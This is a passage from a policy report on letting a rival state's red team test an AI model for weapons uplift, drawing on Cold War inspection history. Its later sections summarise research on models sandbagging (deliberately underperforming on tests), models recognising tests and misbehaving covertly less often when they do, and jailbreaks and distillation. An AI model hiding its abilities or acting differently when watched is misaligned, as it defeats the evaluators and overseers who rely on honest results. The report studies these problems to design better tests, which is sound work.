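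**The Trilateral Agreement.** In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia issued a joint statement meant to regularise the visits. Deputy Foreign Minister Grigory Berdennikov led the Russian delegation, according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). He then told a news conference that Moscow had run an offensive programme from 1946 until March 1992 (Los Angeles Times, 1992). He had accompanied the Soviet experts to America in December 1991, when the programme was, by his dates, still running.

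Russia agreed to open any non-military biological site at any time, subject to the protection of commercial secrets. Leitenberg says it also committed to opening the Ministry of Defence's facilities. Kelly lists no such promise among the agreed steps, though he says procedures for visiting military sites soon dominated the talks. No Western team entered a military site under the process, and the ministry's three main biological laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

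The first joint exercise showed that rivals can examine the same evidence and still agree on little. In November 1992, a Russian commission examined Pasechnik's former institute with American and British observers, who ended up asking the questions while the Russians watched. The commission found nothing wrong with the institute's current work, but the observers left deeply frustrated by that work and by the superficial inquiry.

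For the visits of 1993 and 1994, the Western side had to give 24 hours' notice and state its concerns in writing. It could visit only four sites. Two of the plants shared their grounds with other organisations of concern, and the Russians applied a legal definition of "site" that put the neighbouring buildings off limits unless the visitors gave up one of their other sites. A host could similarly define a declared model narrowly, leaving out the tools, databases or companion models that make it useful to a weapons scientist.

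Even so, at the three plants new to them the teams found aerosol test chambers, production halls hardened against attack, space for weapons-filling lines and stricter containment than the current work required. This was good evidence of activity after 1975, when the treaty came into force, but much weaker evidence about what was happening in 1994. Kelly concedes that intelligence and politics influenced how the West interpreted what the teams saw, and that by 2002 opinions differed widely on whether the Russian programme was operating, dormant or beyond revival. The teams reported only to Washington and London, and the three governments never wrote a joint assessment that others could examine.

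The Russian return visits caused a different kind of trouble, over commercial secrets. Pfizer was so worried about its own that it admitted the visitors to its site in Vigo, Indiana, only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. There they saw the remains of a wartime anthrax and bomb-filling plant, clearly from the 1940s. Kelly thinks the visits were unlikely to have harmed Pfizer, but the company's anger spread through the American drug industry and contributed to Washington's rejection of a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. Evans Medical in Liverpool had a much easier time. Government advisers helped it prepare, and it showed the Russians that it did not make anthrax and had only packaged vaccine.

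The process ended without a formal break. Rules discussed in 1994 would have limited visits to two days and excluded parts of a location. The Americans and British gave a confidential account of their former programmes, and Russia eventually replied with a presentation that fell far short of what they expected. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for the failure of the talks. Kelly also criticises Russia but adds that nobody had the resolve to continue, and that Washington never answered the Russian foreign minister's last letter, in April 1996.

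Kelly considers Moscow's demand for return visits the first step in the West's loss of confidence, because it shifted attention away from Russia and made counter-allegations possible. But he admits that reciprocity also kept the process going. It probably helped Soviet officials persuade the directors of secret institutes to let foreigners in, too.

American and European programmes later paid to convert Biopreparat and agricultural facilities to civilian work, which opened some sites that inspections had not. Leitenberg says this access gave assurance that the facilities had become legitimate. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002) also counts the personal relationships formed through joint projects as a benefit. Kelly, writing the same year, thought such initiatives had built some confidence but rarely gave convincing proof of compliance.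 None of these programmes covered the closed military laboratories.

### Measuring nuclear explosions in 1988

The Joint Verification Experiment had a much narrower purpose. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither had ratified it. The Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. It argued that seismic readings from abroad were too imprecise to settle the matter, and wanted to measure large Soviet tests on site.

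In August 1988 Soviet scientists took their instruments to the Nevada Test Site, and in September an American team did the same at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Each host exploded a device with an intended yield between 100 and 150 kilotons while both sides took measurements.

The Americans used a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into the device's shaft or a hole drilled beside it. When the device explodes, the shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes the cable, shortening it from the bottom up. Equipment on the surface sends rapid pulses down the cable and times their return to track the cable's remaining length. A bigger explosion drives the shock wave outwards faster, so scientists who know the properties of the rock can calculate the yield. The two sides also recorded the explosions at distant seismic stations.

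US officials put the uncertainty of the CORRTEX cable method at about 30% and that of remote seismic estimates at a factor of two. Distant instruments might therefore measure a 150-kiloton test as anything from 75 to 300 kilotons, while CORRTEX would put it between about 105 and 195. Many seismologists thought the official uncertainty for their method was too high. Much of the dispute came from geology. The hard rock under Semipalatinsk carries seismic waves more efficiently than the rock in Nevada, so applying the Nevada formula to a Soviet test would overestimate its yield. An explosion measured at close range gave both methods a common reference point.

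The experiment helped the two governments finish new verification rules, which they signed in June 1990. Under these rules, the other side could bring its own equipment to measure the shock wave from any test planned above 50 kilotons. The US Senate approved the treaty that September by 98 to 0, and it came into force in December, 16 years after the two governments had signed it. Better relations under Gorbachev also contributed, and the experiment itself resulted from them.

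A physical measurement left less room for dispute because the treaty had already fixed the quantity and the limit. Both teams also recorded the same explosion, so a false figure from one would have stood out against the other's data. Neither had to decide what the host intended, a question the biological inspectors could not settle. But the method's accuracy depended on the rock and on the shape of the container around the device, so the 1990 rules covered both. The rules also let the host install equipment to stop the visitors' cables from picking up signals that might reveal the weapon's design.

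The experiment was a demonstration, and neither state had any reason to cheat. It showed that the measurement worked and that rivals could carry it out together, but not how the method would perform against a host trying to defeat it. Baker's wider history is somewhat reassuring, because on-site inspections of American and Soviet missiles also relied mostly on simple measurement, and the strongest of those systems had no known major failure.

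### The UN inspections in Iraq

The UN Security Council set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, after the 1991 Gulf War to oversee the removal of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It was formally an international body, but governments lent it its inspectors, and many of the key experts came from the United States and Britain, which had just fought Iraq. Kelly, who advised UNSCOM on biological weapons, notes that important inspectors from all three countries in the trilateral visits later worked for UNSCOM.

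Iraq, which was under sanctions, had accepted the inspections as a condition of the ceasefire. Formally, inspectors could go anywhere, take samples, read documents and leave cameras running. They oversaw the destruction of large chemical stocks, and in 1995 they got Iraq to admit to its biological weapons programme. Iraq admitted more only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected that August. Kelly sees a parallel with the Soviet case, since both governments denied everything until a well-placed defector made denial untenable, and then admitted only part of what they had done.

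Iraq had long complained that the inspectors were spies, which turned out to be partly true. From 1996, UNSCOM secretly listened to Iraqi security forces' radio traffic, with help from several governments, to learn how they moved and hid forbidden material. The operation served the inspectors' mandate, but the recordings could also help anyone trying to overthrow Saddam.

In January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that American intelligence had used this work for its own purposes. In March the Post reported that, in a separate operation, US agents had hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's remote monitoring system without the commission's knowledge, to intercept Iraqi military communications. American officials publicly defended their help as support UNSCOM had requested, and Richard Butler, its chairman, denied that he had allowed spying. How much UNSCOM's leaders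 knew remains disputed, as does how far the intelligence served purposes other than disarmament.

By then the inspections had ended. UNSCOM withdrew in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq. The bombing targets included the security organisations that inspectors had been investigating, which strengthened the suspicion, although the two governments also had other sources of information about those organisations. A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission whose staff had to be UN employees, not experts on loan from governments. Its inspectors did not enter Iraq until November 2002.

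After the spying, even governments with no sympathy for Saddam had reason to doubt UNSCOM's weapons findings because of the inspectors' nationality and employer, although the spying did not make those findings false.

### How often treaties use the parties' own inspectors

Despite these problems, states have usually preferred to do their own inspecting. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms-control agreements that includes 99 verified compliance mechanisms from 1959 to 2015. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) analysed it during a short research exercise in April 2026. They report in *Who Watches?* that the parties inspect each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms (95%) in two-party agreements. Under agreements with more members, the share is only 53%, and international bodies do the rest.

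A rival-state red team's test would begin with suspicion, as challenge verification does. International bodies carry out nine of the 13 provisions for challenge verification, although they account for only 21% of all mechanisms. They also tend to get access to wider areas, whereas the parties' own inspectors more often examine particular items in depth. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters in adversarial settings. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) similarly argues that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

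The data fit that reading but do not establish it. Nearly all the institutional mechanisms belong to agreements with many members, where having every state inspect every other would be impractical. Negotiators may have chosen an institution for that reason and added a challenge right for a different reason. The database also records what agreements provide for, and a provision can go unused for decades, as the Chemical Weapons Convention shows. It does not record whether the inspected state or anyone else believed the inspectors.

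Inspection by a rival was routine in one of the two-party cases. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 30 Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked that no truck leaving it carried a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also point out that all seven bans on concealment in the database come from two-party agreements. Rivals who inspect each other seem to have tried harder to forbid the tricks they expected.

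### When hostile inspectors were believed

Inspectors from a rival state were most credible when they had a narrow question to answer and a measurement that the host could repeat. At Semipalatinsk and Votkinsk, the two sides had agreed on what would count as a violation before anyone arrived. At Obolensk and Fort Detrick, each team had to infer a purpose from tanks, walls and dust, and each government could interpret that evidence to suit itself. Model testing falls between these cases. A rival and a host can agree on tasks and scores and both run them on the same model, but uplift has no unit comparable to the kiloton. As Andersson Sundén and colleagues put it, the question becomes whether a capability is dangerous, not whether a substance is present.

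Inside information made up for some of this vagueness. The Western teams could see through the cover stories because Pasechnik, and later Alibek, had told their governments what the buildings were for. A red team without such a source would be less able to recognise a model that its host had prepared for the visit. But secret information can persuade only people with access to it. The American and British governments believed their inspectors early on, while everyone else had to wait for Russia's own admission, which Kelly thinks the visits encouraged.

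The inspectors also needed a government willing to accept an unwelcome finding. The December 1991 visit is the only one of these cases in which a rival's experts apparently found an accusation false, and their superiors seem to have reported the opposite. This makes it the most relevant case for a host hoping a hostile team will clear its model, but it also depends more than the others on a single witness.

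This evidence comes from a handful of cases, most involving the same three states in the decade around the end of the Cold War. Except in Iraq, the hosts had agreed to be inspected, and refused visits produced no findings to compare. We can say who was right only in unusual cases, where the truth came out later through defectors, captured records or a government's collapse. We still don't know who was right about the Russian military laboratories that nobody visited.

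## Who would test, and how much access they would need

Two scientists on the Soviet team that toured American biological sites in 1991 reportedly disagreed with its military members about what they had seen. If a rival state sends a red team to test an AI model, its choice of members will affect what the team can find, what it will report and whether the host will let it in.

### Four kinds of team

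The rival could send its own weapons scientists, nominate civilian experts, approve experts from third countries, or join a mixed team under a neutral chair. Any of these teams needs some people who know the weapon and others who know how to get the most out of a model. An engineer may get useful answers from a model that a virologist would have given up on, but may also be impressed by a protocol that the virologist would see is wrong.

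The ratings below are judgements, drawn from the theories of biased experts and the arms-control cases, because no such team is on record.

| Team | Motive to find uplift | Skill | Secrets it brings | Host's likely consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's weapons scientists | Strong, but with the most reason to hide a find | Highest on weapons | Most | Unlikely |
| Civilian experts the rival nominates | Fairly strong | High in biology and cyber, low in nuclear design | Some | Possible |
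| Third-country experts the rival approves | Moderate | Varies by country | Few | Fairly likely |
| Mixed team with a neutral chair | Uneven | High if members share what they know | Some, partly held back | Fairly likely for a narrow claim |

Weapons scientists are the best judges of whether an answer would help, because they know which steps most programmes fail at. But they may not be able to use that knowledge, because to test the model on a hard step they have to type a question about it into the host's computers, and the question hints at what their own country has worked on. If their government forbids the best questions, the team's detection probability will be lower than its qualifications suggest. States that have joined the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons can't admit to employing scientists to develop them, so they would presumably send staff from defence laboratories.

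Civilian testers would have fewer state secrets to reveal. Universities and security companies employ many of the people who know most about viruses or software flaws, so a rival loses little skill by sending civilians to test a biology or cyber claim. It loses much more by sending them to test a nuclear claim, because the most important design knowledge is secret. The host can read a civilian's publications before agreeing to a visit, but it can't know what instructions the rival's government has given them.

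Experts from third countries are easier for the host to accept and for other governments to believe. A rival that has approved each tester by name will also find it harder to dismiss them afterwards, as Russia dismissed the OPCW's inspectors. But testers who succeed will have learned how to get weapons help from a model, and they may come from countries that have no such weapons.

In a mixed team, the chair can settle disputes about procedure, and members from different countries can check each other's reports. That should make both concealment and false accusation harder. However, the rival's experts may avoid asking their most revealing questions in front of foreign colleagues. The chair could let them work alone for part of the time, with their logs sealed unless a dispute arises.

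*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests another arrangement for its highest level of assurance: several independently selected teams with no shared dependencies. It predicts that governments would have to be involved, and that the auditors might need security clearances and might have to come from more than one jurisdiction. It also calls for auditors to be free of political influence, which would exclude a rival's team. Separate teams would protect the rival's questions better than a mixed team, but more people would need access to the model.

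For testing claims about biological or cyber weapons, the best starting point seems to be a mixed team built around civilians whom the rival state nominates. It would keep most of the skill and some of the hostility of a full rival-state team, and a host might accept it. This kind of team would probably not work for nuclear weapons, because only people with secret knowledge could judge the model's most important answers.

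### How people classify access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. At AL1 (black-box access), testers send queries and read the answers. At AL2 (grey-box access), they can also train the model further on their own data and see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. At AL3 (white-box access), they can examine and change the model's internal states while it runs, and read the developer's full internal test reports.

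*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for RUSI that Google supported, uses the same three access levels as Charnock and colleagues but assigns some permissions differently. Charnock and colleagues put a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering, at AL1, while Hurel and colleagues put the raw version at AL2. Hurel and colleagues also include the weights at AL3, where Charnock and colleagues list only internal states and training signals, which a developer can expose without letting the weights leave its servers. A host and a rival that agreed on "AL3 access" could therefore disagree about whether the rival was entitled to see the weights, so the terms should list each permission separately.

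Neither framework was designed for testers from a rival state. Hurel and colleagues exclude government testers, and their security controls rely on the evaluator having a legitimate purpose.

### From the public product to long agent runs

Queries to the public product can test a claim about safeguards, such as the claim that ordinary users cannot reach a model's biology capabilities. Testing a claim about the underlying model takes more access, because a refusal looks much the same whether or not the model could have answered correctly.

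*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) shows how much test results can depend on access. The OpenAI study tested gpt-oss, a model whose weights the company was about to publish. On one set of long-answer questions about biological threats, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training that removed the refusals and improved its biology, the model beat the experts' score of roughly 20%. A red team with access only to the public version would have measured its refusals and missed how well it could answer after that training.

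A host that offers only public access offers very little, since a rival can usually open ordinary accounts without the host's permission. Charnock and colleagues write that limits on the number of queries may also prevent testers from getting statistically meaningful results. If testers succeeded even with this limited access, they would still refute the host's claim about its safeguards.

The next level of access is a version of the model with safeguards off, which lets the team test threshold claims about advice, such as the claim that the model can't talk a novice through making a known agent. Charnock and colleagues already include such versions in AL1, along with the ability to switch filters on and off, so this access is less unusual than it may sound. This version can't be used to test the safeguards, so a host that makes claims about both the model's capabilities and its safeguards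 has to supply versions with safeguards on and off. Testing it also doesn't show what the model can do when it can run software and work on a problem for days.

Claims about cyber weapons and expert users need that third step, tools and long agent runs. An agent is a model that plans and acts over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a computer terminal. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tried to improve an agent built on an openly available model. They limited themselves to eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, or the equivalent, and used no stronger model or outside knowledge. The agent's success rate on hacking puzzles from a competition for high-school students rose by more than 40% relative to its starting rate. A red team that skipped this work would have badly underestimated the agent.

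Wei and colleagues think extra effort is especially productive in cybersecurity because an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked and, if the target hasn't changed, try again. In biology, finding out whether the model's advice was any good may take weeks of laboratory work. A red team working on biology therefore gains less from more computing, and more from expert judges, than one working on cybersecurity.

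Effort doesn't always help much in cyber either. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss specifically for hacking, but its gain on professional-level puzzles was small and within the margin of error. Three other methods each added no more than four percentage points. Without hints, the agent succeeded in none of the simulated networks, where it had to chain many steps together. The researchers blame general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon, which OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to overcome. The two results are compatible because a red team gains most from elicitation where the developer has left the most undone, and a rival won't know beforehand how much the developer has left undone. The scores come from models from 2025 or earlier and don't measure the abilities of current ones.

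### Further training

If the rival fears that someone will steal the weights, or that the host's own laboratories will adapt the model, its red team needs to train the model further. Queries alone can't test for either risk, because a thief or a weapons laboratory could also train the model.

Wallace and colleagues designed their study around an adversary with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss on biology tasks and gave it a web browser. Its scores rose substantially on many biology tests, mostly because it stopped refusing and could search the web. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and it beat OpenAI's o3 model on only one of the company's internal tests, by one point.

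OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports its safety advisers' conclusion that even the version trained for misuse did not reach "High". At that level, a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. This is a useful precedent because it tested a threshold claim with training access, but the host did the testing. Wallace and colleagues also say they may have missed something because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A rival state could try larger training sets, more advanced tools, and restoring those documents.

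Training access also creates a problem for the host, because a team that trains a model on its own weapons data may add knowledge the model lacked and then present the result as uplift. Wei and colleagues barred outside knowledge from their experiment partly because it obscures how much the model contributed. A fair test would train an openly available model with the same data and computing power. If that model improves just as much, the danger comes from the rival's data. Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to train their comparison models this way, and they acknowledge that their results therefore understate what those models could do.

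The strongest reason for allowing further training is that the host may have hidden an ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute to detect sandbagging, which means concealing ability during a test. One team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests. Another team of three or four people had to identify those models.

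In 160 person-hours, without training the models further, the investigators classified only one of the five correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three honest models as sandbagging. With 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, they identified the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. The investigators had done better in an easier trial game, in which the first team made only a token effort at deception. Their success therefore depended heavily on how hard their opponents tried, and a state has more resources than a few researchers.

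The result is less discouraging for a rival red team than it looks from the score. Further training on the relevant tasks restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The investigators did badly because honest models sometimes improved too, so an improvement did not prove deceit. But a red team testing a no-uplift claim only needs to know how capable the model is. Whether a dangerous ability was hidden or merely undeveloped matters only if the rival also wants to accuse the host of cheating.

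Training on other tasks, where the models had not been underperforming, failed to recover the hidden ability. A red team that trains the model only on harmless work might therefore fail to recover a hidden weapons ability. Training on the sensitive tasks requires people who know the right answers, so a rival that keeps those people at home to protect secrets loses some of the value of training access.

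Taylor and colleagues warn that their artificial sandbaggers may be easier to unlock than real ones. They used tests with clear right answers and built both sandbagging models in the final game from the same base model. They could not estimate a detection rate because the study had only ten models and one team of investigators.

### Internals, documents and staff

Inspecting a model's internals can help the team judge whether a low score reflects the model's real ability, though it does not directly measure uplift. In the same contest, tools that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity correctly flagged one sandbagging model. They also raised false alarms, because the opposing team had given some models odd but harmless habits. An internal warning sign therefore justifies a closer search but is too weak to support an accusation. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January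 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models.

A rival can use documents and interviews to test claims about the host's own work, such as whether it ran the tests it describes and whether any contradicted its public conclusion. They can't establish that the model lacks an ability nobody looked for. Even a short written answer may be useful. METR, an independent evaluator, obtained a statement from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. A rival wouldn't simply believe such a statement, but a host that signed a false one would risk exposure by a leak or a defector. Interviews can also reveal contradictions between staff and their superiors, as they did at Koltsovo.

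A host might offer more of one kind of access to avoid giving another, for instance by allowing further training while keeping its training data secret. Charnock and colleagues think such trades can help but warn that one kind of access doesn't replace another. Some hidden behaviour is very hard to find from outside, even if the testers have read many documents.

*Frontier AI Auditing* grades how confident outsiders can be in the result. Its first level, AAL-1, is an assessment of a few weeks, mostly through queries, at an estimated cost of $300,000 to $600,000. It can miss deliberate concealment and abilities that need sophisticated elicitation. AAL-2 takes months and costs $1 million or more, but the auditors still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. AAL-3 involves years of white-box access and should catch most concealment. Only AAL-4 is designed for a well-resourced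 party that is trying to cheat, and the paper names US–China cooperation as a possible use. In January 2026, the paper described AAL-4 as infeasible at the time but possibly ready in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

AAL-1 covers a single system, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 cover whole companies, including undisclosed training runs. Testing one declared model is a much smaller job than auditing a whole company. But a rival that gets three weeks of queries has a level of access meant for auditors who trust the company.

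### Models that recognise a test

Test results can mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3. When the researchers removed passages in which the model reasoned that it might be in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

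A model can suspect that it is being tested without saying so. In its model Mythos Preview, Anthropic found unspoken test awareness in the internal activity at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% in the written reasoning, so reading only the written reasoning would have missed most of it.

This evidence concerns whether models deceive people, and it doesn't show that they hide weapons knowledge when they suspect a test. Apollo also evaluates models for developers, so it has an interest in wider access for evaluators. But a red team's work would be unusually easy to recognise, because few ordinary users spend weeks asking about pathogens. A dishonest host could exploit this by training a model to do badly whenever the rival's testers used it.

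The chair could make the test harder for the model to recognise by mixing the team's queries with routine ones from other users. The team could check whether the model does worse on questions that look like a test than on similar questions framed as ordinary work. Apollo wants evaluators to have access to the model's raw chain of thought and internal activity, versions with fewer safeguards, and the ability to train the model further. If a developer can make its model treat a test as real use, Apollo wants outsiders to be able to do so too. If the host refuses all of these, the rival should assume a lower detection probability.

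### How time and access combine

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got one week. They expect testers with three weeks or less to find mainly obvious problems, because that leaves no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

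Extra testing time won't help a red team find an ability that its access doesn't let it reach. Suppose queries alone could reveal at most 40% of the uplift a model might give, and training the model further raises that limit to 80%. Suppose also that the team finds half of what it can reach in the first ten days, half of the remainder in the next ten, and so on. With these illustrative values, the detection probability grows as follows.

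| Working days | Queries only | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 40 | 0.38 | 0.75 |

Twenty days of testing with training access beat any number of days without it. If the team reports honestly, its silence would lower a third state's estimate of the probability of uplift from 20% to 18% in the weakest case and to 6% in the strongest.

Deciding when to stop testing is harder. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, so there is no clear point at which testers have done enough elicitation. It suggests matching the effort that a motivated bad actor would make. That standard is very demanding when the claim is that a model gives no uplift to state weapons programmes.

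A team that stops testing when its scores level off may have reached the limit of its method rather than the limit of the model. In the contest that Taylor and colleagues ran, more prompting would not reliably have exposed the hidden abilities, but training did expose them. Level scores are therefore convincing evidence of a model's limit only after the team has tried quite different methods.

### Specimen terms

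The terms below are illustrative, and no government has proposed them. They assume the host claims that its model, with safeguards off, cannot replace the scarce specialist an expert team would need to develop a new biological weapon.

| Term | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Team | 12 people: five biologists and four AI engineers nominated by the rival, two third-country experts it approves, and a neutral chair |
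| Days | 40 working days, in two blocks of 20 with a three-week gap |
| Computing | Up to $2 million of computing on the host's machines, at least half of it reserved for further training |
| Model versions | The declared model with safeguards on, the same model with safeguards off, and a copy for further training |
| Comparison | An openly available model that receives the same training data and computing |
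| Retesting | Five days after any update to the weights or tools; a full test if scores rise by an agreed margin, and in any case after a year |
| Stopping rule | Stop when a joint panel upholds a finding of uplift, or after day 40. The team may stop from day 30 if two different methods, one of them further training, have each gone ten days without a meaningful gain |

A larger team raises the detection probability by following more leads at once. In the example above, six people reach a probability of 0.60 in 20 days and 0.75 in 40. If 12 people worked exactly twice as fast, they would reach 0.75 in 20 days. The real gain would be smaller, since colleagues with similar training tend to have the same ideas. For the same reason, the two third-country experts may add more than two extra biologists from the rival would.

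The three-week gap gives the team time to design new tests based on what it learned in the first block, without adding testing days. Extra computing helps most when the budget is small. Wei and colleagues got a large improvement from eight processor-hours and found diminishing returns as they allowed more attempts and longer runs. A budget of $2 million roughly matches that of the adversary Wallace and colleagues imagined, so a finding of no uplift would be weak evidence about what a state willing to spend a hundred times more could do.

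The list of model versions can change the detection probability more than any other term. If the host removed the version with safeguards off and the copy for training, the team could test for all 40 days and learn almost nothing about this claim. The list is only as useful as the proof that the host is running the models listed. The comparison model doesn't help the team find uplift, but it makes a false accusation harder to sustain.

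Retesting is necessary because a detection probability of 0.75 applies only to the version the team tested. After an update, a five-day retest can catch a large change by replaying stored tasks, but it would probably miss a subtle one. The team should keep some tasks secret for the retest. The yearly test covers the risk that somebody discovers a better way to use an unchanged model.

The stopping rule ends the test as soon as the panel upholds a finding, so that the team doesn't collect more weapons help than it needs as proof. Letting the team stop at day 30 would lower the detection probability in the example only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.70, and the host would get its computers back two weeks early. A rival that wanted a weak test could abuse this permission, so the chair should have to confirm that the team really tried both methods.

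Both sides would still be guessing at the detection probability unless they measured it. Before the test, the chair could give the team a set of practice models, ten of which had a harmless hidden ability. If the team found eight of the ten, the best estimate would be 80%, but with so few models the 95% confidence interval would run from about 44% to 97%. A harmless ability may also be easier to find than a dangerous one. And a rival that didn't want anyone to be reassured when it reported finding nothing could fail the practice round on purpose.

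## What the testers could take, and how that could be limited

A rival state's red team would spend weeks with a model that its own country may want to copy. Its members would also type questions about weapons into computers that a foreign state controls. Both governments would want protection before agreeing to a test, but a measure that protects one can expose the other or make uplift harder to find.

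### What the host could lose

The most serious loss would be the weights, because a state that copied them could run the model without filters indefinitely. But testers don't need a copy of the weights. They can even fine-tune the model on the host's servers, so stealing the weights would take a break-in, a bribed employee or a device left behind during the visit.

Anyone who collects enough of a model's answers can train another model on them, a technique called distillation that requires no break-in. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces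 of words) since 2024. The advisory's title, as NSA announced it, calls the campaigns "industrial-scale". *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers and sent requests by several routes to gain unauthorized access.

The agencies also said that China's government was probably aware of the campaigns and that the campaigns strengthened China's military and its ability to carry out cyberattacks. China denied the accusation the next day. *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who credited China's progress to its own science and called the accusations false. The commerce ministry also called them groundless, but defended distillation as a common, neutral technique that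 American companies also use. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published by the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry threatened to retaliate if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese AI companies.

Outsiders can't easily check the American account. The US developers that made similar complaints compete with the accused companies, and both the September advisory and a White House memo in April came shortly before meetings between the two presidents. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the April memo described proxy accounts and attempts to get around models' safeguards. The developers have at least published figures. The legal and security site Lawfare reports that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and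 that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

The dispute would affect a test even if the accusations were false. American officials who believe them would worry that a Chinese red team had come to copy the model, while Chinese officials who reject them might see strict limits on their team as another attempt to hold China back.

Testers may also learn how to defeat the safeguards on the public product. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that government, private and internal teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that bypasses the safeguards across a wide range of requests, but Anthropic thinks someone eventually will. A rival team that found one might keep it secret for its own country to use. The rules could require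 the team to report every jailbreak, but the host couldn't tell whether it had reported them all.

If the team gets weapons help from the model, its members will remember some of it. How much their country gains depends on what it could already get from its own models and experts. The gain is likely to be largest when the host has a clear lead in AI, which is also when the rival has the most reason to want a test.

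### What the testers and everyone else could lose

Even a single question can hint at what the testers' country has worked on, and a series can reveal more. If a chemist asks twenty questions about one step of a process and none about the steps before it, the host may guess that her country has already solved those. She also shows that she knew an answer was wrong when she drops a line of questioning after hearing it.

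Marking schemes and training data reveal even more. A marking scheme for hard weapons questions contains the right answers, and a dataset good enough to make the model better at weapons work could effectively summarize what a laboratory has learned.

Decoy questions would help a little. With nine decoys for every real question, the host would have to work out which tenth of the questions were real. But a team limited to 10,000 questions could then ask only 1,000 real ones, and the host might use its own model to pick out the decoys.

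Other countries have an interest in the records of the test. If the team succeeds, the log will contain the dangerous answer and the method that produced it. A terrorist group could use these without any of the team's skill. If each copy of the log had a 2% chance of leaking in any year, the chance of at least one leak would be 45% for three copies kept for ten years, compared with 4% for a single copy destroyed after two years.

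Encrypting that copy and splitting the key between the host and the rival would make theft harder, but either state could then block an audit by refusing to cooperate. Splitting the key among five members of the joint panel, from different countries, might work better if opening the log required any four of them.

### What the law forbids

No weapons treaty mentions hostile tests of AI models. The table separates what the rules clearly require from how they might apply to a test.

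| Rule | Settled | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article I | Members may not assist anyone, in any way, to do what the treaty bans | Letting testers draw out a weapons method could be assistance |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article III | Members may not assist any state, group of states or international organisation to make or acquire biological weapons | The same |
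| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article I | Nuclear-weapon states may not assist any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire nuclear weapons | A test between the United States and China falls outside this ban, but adding a Brazilian tester could bring it inside |
| US Atomic Energy Act | Data on nuclear weapon design are restricted unless the government declassifies them | The restriction covers a design that a company's model produces |
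| US export controls | Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can require a licence | Answering a foreign tester's prompts is such a release |

Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention is worded broadly enough that a cautious government lawyer could worry that the test would breach it. A host could reply that it arranged the test to show that its model gives no help, and that both the chemical and biological treaties allow work for protective purposes. This defence is reasonable while the host believes its claim. It becomes weaker if the team demonstrates uplift on the fifth day and the host lets it continue for another 35 days. The host therefore has a legal reason to stop the test at the first upheld finding.

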